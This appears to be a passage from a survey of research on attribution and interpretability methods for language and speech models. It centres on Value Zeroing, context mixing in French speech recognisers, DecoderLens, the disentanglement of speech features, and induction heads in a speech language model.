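Each BLiMP sentence has a single cue to the right answer, but ordinary text often has several that point to the same answer. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied such text in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* They had the model predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that reveal the person's gender. In a text about the actor Ron Masak, the cues before "his" were "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He".

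They compared BERT with GPT-2, a decoder-only model, which generates text by predicting each word from only the words before it. The test set had 287 biographies for each number of cues, and the analysis covered only correct predictions. According to Value Zeroing, BERT relied mainly on the first cue, starting in the middle layers, while GPT-2 relied more on the later cues. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. Since the first cue in a biography is usually a name, the team also replaced names with "he" or "she", and the pattern stayed the same.

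Amirzadeh and colleagues then checked whether the predictions depended on the same cues, with a method they call value patching. They made a second version of each text with the genders reversed and stored its value vectors. They ran the original text again, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with its counterpart from the reversed text, and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The objection to zero vectors applies less here, because the replacement comes from a real sentence.

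The two methods agreed, with one exception. When GPT-2 had only two cues, the first mattered more to the prediction. This makes sense because the cues were usually a first name and a surname, and a surname gives little information about gender. The agreement is useful evidence for Value Zeroing because patching measures the model's answer, not just its representations. But the evidence isn't fully independent, since both methods intervene on value vectors.

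Amirzadeh and colleagues present the difference as one between encoder-only and decoder-only models, but one small model of each type is limited evidence for that. GPT-2 was also much worse at the task, with 77.9% accuracy after fine-tuning compared with BERT's 97.8%. The results do establish that these two models use redundant cues differently, which a test with one cue per sentence could not have shown.

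### Larger generative models

The evidence for Value Zeroing on larger models is mixed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared it with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring words 5% at a time and recorded how readily the model changed its answer. The more readily it changed, the better the method had identified the words the answer depended on.

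Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama, at 0.29 compared with 0.28 for raw attention and 0.23 for random scores. Raw attention did better on Mistral, at 0.30 compared with 0.28 for Value Zeroing. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, Value Zeroing did best on both sets of film reviews, but when the model had to answer a question about a passage, it scored 0.25, barely above random at 0.23. Most gradient methods scored about 0.30 on that task.

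Huang and Chan also tested a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. This time they blanked words at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores and were adjusted so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. When they removed the important words, Value Zeroing scored 0.378, random scores 0.377 and raw attention 0.416. When they kept the important words, Value Zeroing scored 0.593, ahead of random scores at 0.510 but again behind attention at 0.619.

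These tests go beyond what Value Zeroing was defined in 2023 to measure, which is how much a representation changes within one layer. Huang and Chan suggest that it should in theory set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure prediction probabilities, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing on the prediction. But a representation can change a lot without changing the answer, so there is no reason to expect such a limit. The results still weaken the case for using Value Zeroing to explain the answers of large models.

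Value Zeroing is also slow, because the layer's outputs must be recomputed for every token. With Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and Chan needed about 45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for raw attention. That is acceptable for a study of short sentences but too slow for routine use on long documents.

The good results for raw attention are surprising, and other tests contradict them. *Noiser* (2025) compared methods on six generative models with up to 9 billion parameters. Last-layer attention and attention rollout had average faithfulness scores just below zero, while three gradient methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.59. The comparison did not include Value Zeroing.

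Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also found that raw attention did worst, this time on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They propose a rival score, which measures how far a token's weighted value vector points in the same direction as the attention output:

c_ij = (o_i · α_ij v_j) / |o_i|²

o_i is the attention output for token i, α_ij is the attention weight, and v_j is the value vector after the layer has projected it back to full size. The scores add up to one, and a token whose value vector points away from the output gets a negative score. In the toy example above, attention alone produces the output (0.08, 1), so the cue gets about 0.994 and the filler 0.006. Contribution weights therefore agree with Value Zeroing in this example, and they need only one run of the model, but they ignore the residual connection and the feed-forward network.

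To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of high-scoring or low-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Contribution weights did better than raw attention and two scores based on vector length at every removal rate. The researchers excluded attention sinks from removal because deleting them would have distorted the comparison. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a great deal of attention but contribute little meaning. Huang and Chan do not mention excluding them, which might explain part of the disagreement about raw attention.

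Cunningham and Muça Cirone used the same intervention as Value Zeroing but left its score out of their comparison. Their results support the case against raw attention but don't show whether rerunning the whole layer for every token is worth the extra time.

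## What did his work on speech models find?

Mohebbi and his co-authors had tested Value Zeroing on English sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. French spelling allows a stricter version of that test for speech. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so when a program transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" (she lost the books), the sound of the noun doesn't indicate whether it ends in "s". The program has to rely on the determiner, because the plural "les" sounds different from the singular "le".

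In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues used pairs of homophones to trace how speech recognisers draw on the cue word that tells the two apart. The paper won the Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2023.

### From audio frames to words

The team searched 26 hours of French from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and kept 1,000 recordings. In 720 of them the cue to whether a noun is singular or plural is a determiner. In 257 the cue to a verb's number is a pronoun, and in the other 23 it is the subject noun phrase. The team left out words whose plural sounds different, such as "oeil" and "yeux" (eye, eyes), and any recording in which one of their five models got the cue or the target noun or verb wrong.

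Three of the models were versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with 6, 12 and 24 encoder layers. Whisper's encoder builds representations of the audio, and its decoder uses these and the text it has already written to produce the transcript one token at a time. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are 24-layer encoder-only models that produce text directly from the audio representations. XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French, before other researchers fine-tuned both to transcribe French.

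In these recordings an average word lasts 369 milliseconds and covers 19 frames. The team used software that matches a transcript to its audio to find where each word starts and ends. They then set the value vectors of all the cue's frames to zero at once, reran the layer, and averaged the change over the target's frames:

S(target ← cue) = (1/|I|) Σ_{n∈I} distance(x_n, x_n^¬cue)

Here I is the set of the target's frames, x_n is the normal output for frame n, and x_n^¬cue is the output without the cue's values. For raw attention, they averaged the weights over all pairs of cue and target frames and over all heads. For Whisper, they also scored the mixing between written words in the decoder and the cross-attention that carries information from the audio to the decoder.

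### Where the recognisers use the cue

In XLSR-53, the cue's share of the score was high in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15, while in a copy with random weights it was low and flat across all layers. Whisper-medium's encoder hardly differed from its random copy, apart from slight rises in layers 19–21 and 23–24. The cue contributed strongly in Whisper's decoder, but mainly through the word "les" that the decoder had already generated.

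The team then trained classifiers to tell from the target's representation whether it was singular or plural. For both XLSR models, accuracy spiked in the middle layers, especially layer 10. In Whisper's encoders, it rose gradually, with a jump at layer 20 in the medium version. These are roughly the layers where the cue's share had risen. The test is not very informative for Whisper's decoder, where accuracy was close to perfect but also very high with random weights, probably because the written word shows whether it is singular or plural.

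Finally, they removed the cue and measured how far the model's confidence in the right target fell. Silencing the cue in the audio caused a large drop in the XLSR models but almost none in Whisper. Replacing the written cue in Whisper's decoder with an "unknown" token did cause a large drop, even though the audio was intact.

An encoder-only model that spells "livres" correctly must have identified the noun's number in its encoder, so the tests add only where in the encoder this happens. Whisper's result is more informative because it could have used its encoder or its decoder. However, an "unknown" token is unusual in a transcript, and the team did not blank an unrelated word for comparison, so some of the drop might come from the disruption itself. The two families of models also differ in how they were trained, so architecture may not be the whole explanation.

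Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one phenomenon in one language, with a single cue per target. Amirzadeh's later work on biographies covers several cues, but in text. Mohebbi and colleagues also kept only correct transcriptions. This makes the expectation about the cue much safer, but the study can't show whether recognisers make agreement errors because they miss the cue. The automatic search was also imperfect. One of the paper's examples marks "le club" as the cue in "le club et Alexander se séparent" (the club and Alexander part ways), where the verb is plural because there are two subjects.

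### Attention as half an explanation

Raw attention was nearly uniform in the French tests, while Value Zeroing and Kobayashi's 2020 score gave largely similar results. Mohebbi and his co-authors concluded that attention weights are not a reliable measure of context mixing in speech either.

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They studied three encoder-decoder models with 125 to 878 million parameters, trained on English or on English and Italian. For each word a model wrote, they hid random parts of the audio 20,000 times and recorded how the prediction changed. They then compared the resulting map of which parts mattered with cross-attention.

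For English transcription, the best correlations were between 0.59 and 0.64, and for Italian about 0.49. When Papi and colleagues made similar maps of the encoder's output, which is what cross-attention operates on, the best correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. They read these figures as percentages, which is where the "half" in the title comes from. This reading overstates how much attention explains, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 56% for a correlation of 0.75 and 27% for 0.52.

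The two papers conflict less than they seem to. When a decoder writes "livres", most of the relevant audio is the sound of "livres", and cross-attention can locate that stretch fairly well while revealing nothing about "les". Attention is also much faster to compute. The maps for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics card, compared with two and a half minutes for the transcripts and their attention weights. Attention may well be good enough for adding timestamps to a transcript.

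### Do attribution methods give the same answer twice?

Papi and colleagues had to treat their maps as the reference. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) asked the more basic question of whether such methods give consistent results.

They fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker, and the intent of a spoken command, which consists of an action, an object and a location. Average accuracy was at least 99% on every task. The team then applied four attribution methods and compared the top-scoring 20% of the input between each of the 36 pairs of models:

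agreement = |top₂₀(A_i) ∩ top₂₀(A_j)| / |top₂₀(A_i)|

Here A_i and A_j are the scores from two models for the same recording. Random scores would agree about 20% of the time.

Most combinations of method and input stayed below 60%. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, was barely above chance. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from silence to the real recording, was generally the most consistent. Its median for gender was about 70% when it was applied to the features that wav2vec2 extracts before its Transformer layers, but it did not pass 50% on most tasks. Averaging the scores over whole words afterwards did not help.

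Removing whole words helped only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. No method was consistently reliable for gender and speaker identity, which leave traces throughout a recording.

If the evidence is spread over the whole recording, two equally accurate models could rely on different parts of it, and a perfect method would report different parts for each. Shen and colleagues assume that their nine models use comparable features, but near-identical accuracy doesn't prove that. Low agreement might therefore reflect differences between the models as much as problems with the methods.

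The result gives some mild support to the French study, which also removed a whole word at a time, using Value Zeroing. But Shen and his co-authors did not test Value Zeroing, and a method can give consistent results that are wrong.

### Reading the encoder through the decoder

Another way to examine an encoder is to have the model turn its intermediate layers into text. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, did this with a very simple change. A decoder normally receives the output of the last encoder layer. DecoderLens stops the encoder early and passes on layer i instead:

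DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)_i))

Here w is the input and f is the normalization that the model already applies to its last layer. The method needs no training. Anna Langedijk led the work, which appeared in 2024 in the Findings of NAACL, a major NLP conference.

The team tried it on Whisper with 100 sentences in each of nine languages. In one English example, the speaker said "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". The first seven of Whisper-medium's 24 layers produced nothing, and the next seven produced unrelated text such as "tornado". Layer 15 gave nearly the whole sentence, but with "not news" for "not in use", and layer 21 corrected the error. Most examples followed a similar pattern. Translation into English became possible in later layers than transcription did.

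Whisper's encoder corrects "not news" at about the depth where the French study found slight signs of context mixing in the same encoder. One sentence is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the encoder does some of its context mixing in its later layers.

The team got clearer results from a small model trained to solve logic formulas, because they could control the difficulty. The model had to find truth values that make a formula true, and it succeeded on 93% of new formulas. Layer 3 of its six encoder layers could already solve a list of conditions joined by "and", but it failed on "exactly one of these is true", where the value of one variable depends on the other. For example, given "exactly one of not-d and not-a", layer 3 set both variables to false, as if each condition stood alone, while layer 4 solved it correctly.

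The team also asked Flan-T5, a text model, for the capitals of 193 countries. All three sizes of the model did better from an intermediate layer than from the last one when the question used normal capitalization, but the last layer was best when the question was in lower case. When asked about Colombia, one version gave Bogotá at layer 12, "Colombians are a very friendly people" at layer 16, Buenos Aires at layer 19, and "bogota" at layer 24, the final layer.

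These outputs need to be interpreted with caution because the decoder was never trained to read intermediate layers. Langedijk and colleagues point out that an early layer may hold information in a form the decoder can't use, so an empty output doesn't show that the layer holds no information. Well-formed output can also be misleading. When they fed random noise to the logic model's decoder, it still listed variables and truth values in the correct format. DecoderLens is useful for generating hypotheses, which other methods then have to test.

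### Separating what is said from how it sounds

A speech model's representations mix information about the words with information about the speaker's voice. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two after training, without changing the speech model. Ivan Titov, Mohebbi's host in Edinburgh, was a co-author.

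The method relies on an information bottleneck. A small network compresses each frame's representation h into a shorter vector z, and training minimises

prediction error + β × information that z keeps about h

The second term penalises z for keeping anything that doesn't help the prediction. There are two stages:

1. Train a textual vector to transcribe speech, using 17.4 hours of recordings with transcripts. Pitch and voice don't help with spelling, so the penalty removes them.
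2. Freeze the textual vector and train a second, acoustic vector to help it with another task, such as recognising emotion. The words are already available, so the penalty removes them from the new vector.

To check the split, the team trained new classifiers on each vector. The table gives the results for the large version of Wav2Vec2. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy.

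| Representation | Word error rate | Loudness | Pitch | Gender | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.00 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4% |
| Original | 0.56 | 56% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| Textual | 0.37 | 26% | 27% | 52% | 7% |
| Acoustic, trained for emotion | 1.00 | 34% | 38% | 69% | 26% |
| Acoustic, trained for speaker | 1.00 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

The separation is clean, and results for seven other models were similar. Transcription is even more accurate from the textual vector than from the original representation, except in models already fine-tuned for transcription. The penalty is essential, because without it the speaker could be identified from the textual vector of the base version of Wav2Vec2 90% of the time, compared with 7% with it.

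Mohebbi and colleagues also report that two earlier systems for separating speech, FACodec and SpeechSplit, did far worse. The comparison favours their method because they trained its textual vector so that a linear classifier could transcribe it, then tested every system with that kind of classifier. The other two systems were built to reconstruct audio.

They think this could help protect privacy, because an application could process speech without learning who is talking. The table supports this for the textual vector. But a classifier using the emotion vector can still pick the right speaker out of 24 in 26% of cases, and in 52% for the large version of HuBERT, another speech model. Someone trying to identify a speaker could also use a stronger classifier than those tested.

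The paper has changed its title twice. Mohebbi's publications page lists the 2024 preprint as "Disentangling Textual and Acoustic Features of Neural Speech Representations". In July 2025 the team presented it at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as "Posthoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Self-Supervised Speech Encoders". In a revision from October 2026, the team thanks the reviewers and action editors of TACL, a leading NLP journal, which probably means that TACL has accepted the paper or is close to doing so, but no volume or page number has turned up.

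### What models learn from Dutch, and when

Mohebbi's other recent papers are about how speech models learn. Marianne de Heer Kloots led *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), which compared Wav2Vec2 models trained on Dutch alone, on a similar amount of English, and on a larger amount of speech in many languages. The Dutch model represented Dutch sounds and words best, and this advantage coincided with better speech recognition. Trained probes detected the difference well, but measures that need no training detected only part of it.

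The French study had found the same pattern of cue use in XLSR-1, trained on French, and in the multilingual XLSR-53. This doesn't contradict the Dutch result, because the French study included only recordings that both models transcribed correctly, so it could hardly have shown that one was better.

In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) followed six models through training on 831 hours of Dutch speech. The models learned by predicting hidden stretches of audio, without any text. The team tested them for nine kinds of structure, from raw acoustics to grammar, every 1,000 training steps up to 100,000. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds.

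In a typical Wav2Vec2 run, acoustic scores rose sharply in the first 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. At about that point, most linguistic scores overtook those of the non-speech model. Scores for parts of speech did so at about 25,000 steps, and scores for grammatical dependencies between words at about 50,000. The order was less distinct in the second-round HuBERT models, which learn to predict categories derived from an earlier model's middle layer instead of from the sound itself.

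One test again used homophones, such as "aanbelanden" and "aanbelandden", the present and past of a Dutch verb meaning "to end up". The team took three recordings, two of one word and one of its homophone, and checked whether the model's representations of the first two were closer to each other than to the third. The trained models did better than the non-speech model. In 2023 Mohebbi and his co-authors had left open how much of a recogniser's use of context comes from its first training and how much from fine-tuning. The Dutch result suggests that models can learn some of this use of context without text. However, De Heer Kloots and colleagues warn that people may pronounce such words slightly differently, in which case the models could be picking up differences in sound rather than using context.

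### Learning a task from spoken examples

The newest of these models can read text and produce speech. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied SpiritLM, a version of the 7-billion-parameter text model Llama 2 trained further to handle speech. They gave it one to five written sentences, each followed by a recording, and then a new sentence to read aloud. The model picked up the task from one example and did better with two, but more made little difference.

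SpiritLM became substantially worse at producing the right words when the examples were played at double speed, but half speed, flat pitch or low volume did little harm. It also copied the examples' speaking rate to some extent, but not their pitch range.

The team then looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. They ranked heads by this behaviour separately for speech and text, and took the top 50 of each. The two groups shared 25 heads. Switching off either group sharply reduced performance, as did switching off only the 25 heads specific to speech. Switching off the 25 specific to text had less effect, and switching off 50 random heads had little.

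This is causal evidence that the heads matter, which attention patterns alone could not have provided. Pouw and colleagues conclude that the heads let SpiritLM learn from examples. But they tested the damaged model only on prompts with examples, so the heads might also be needed to produce intelligible speech in general. Running the same test on prompts without examples would help distinguish between these possibilities.
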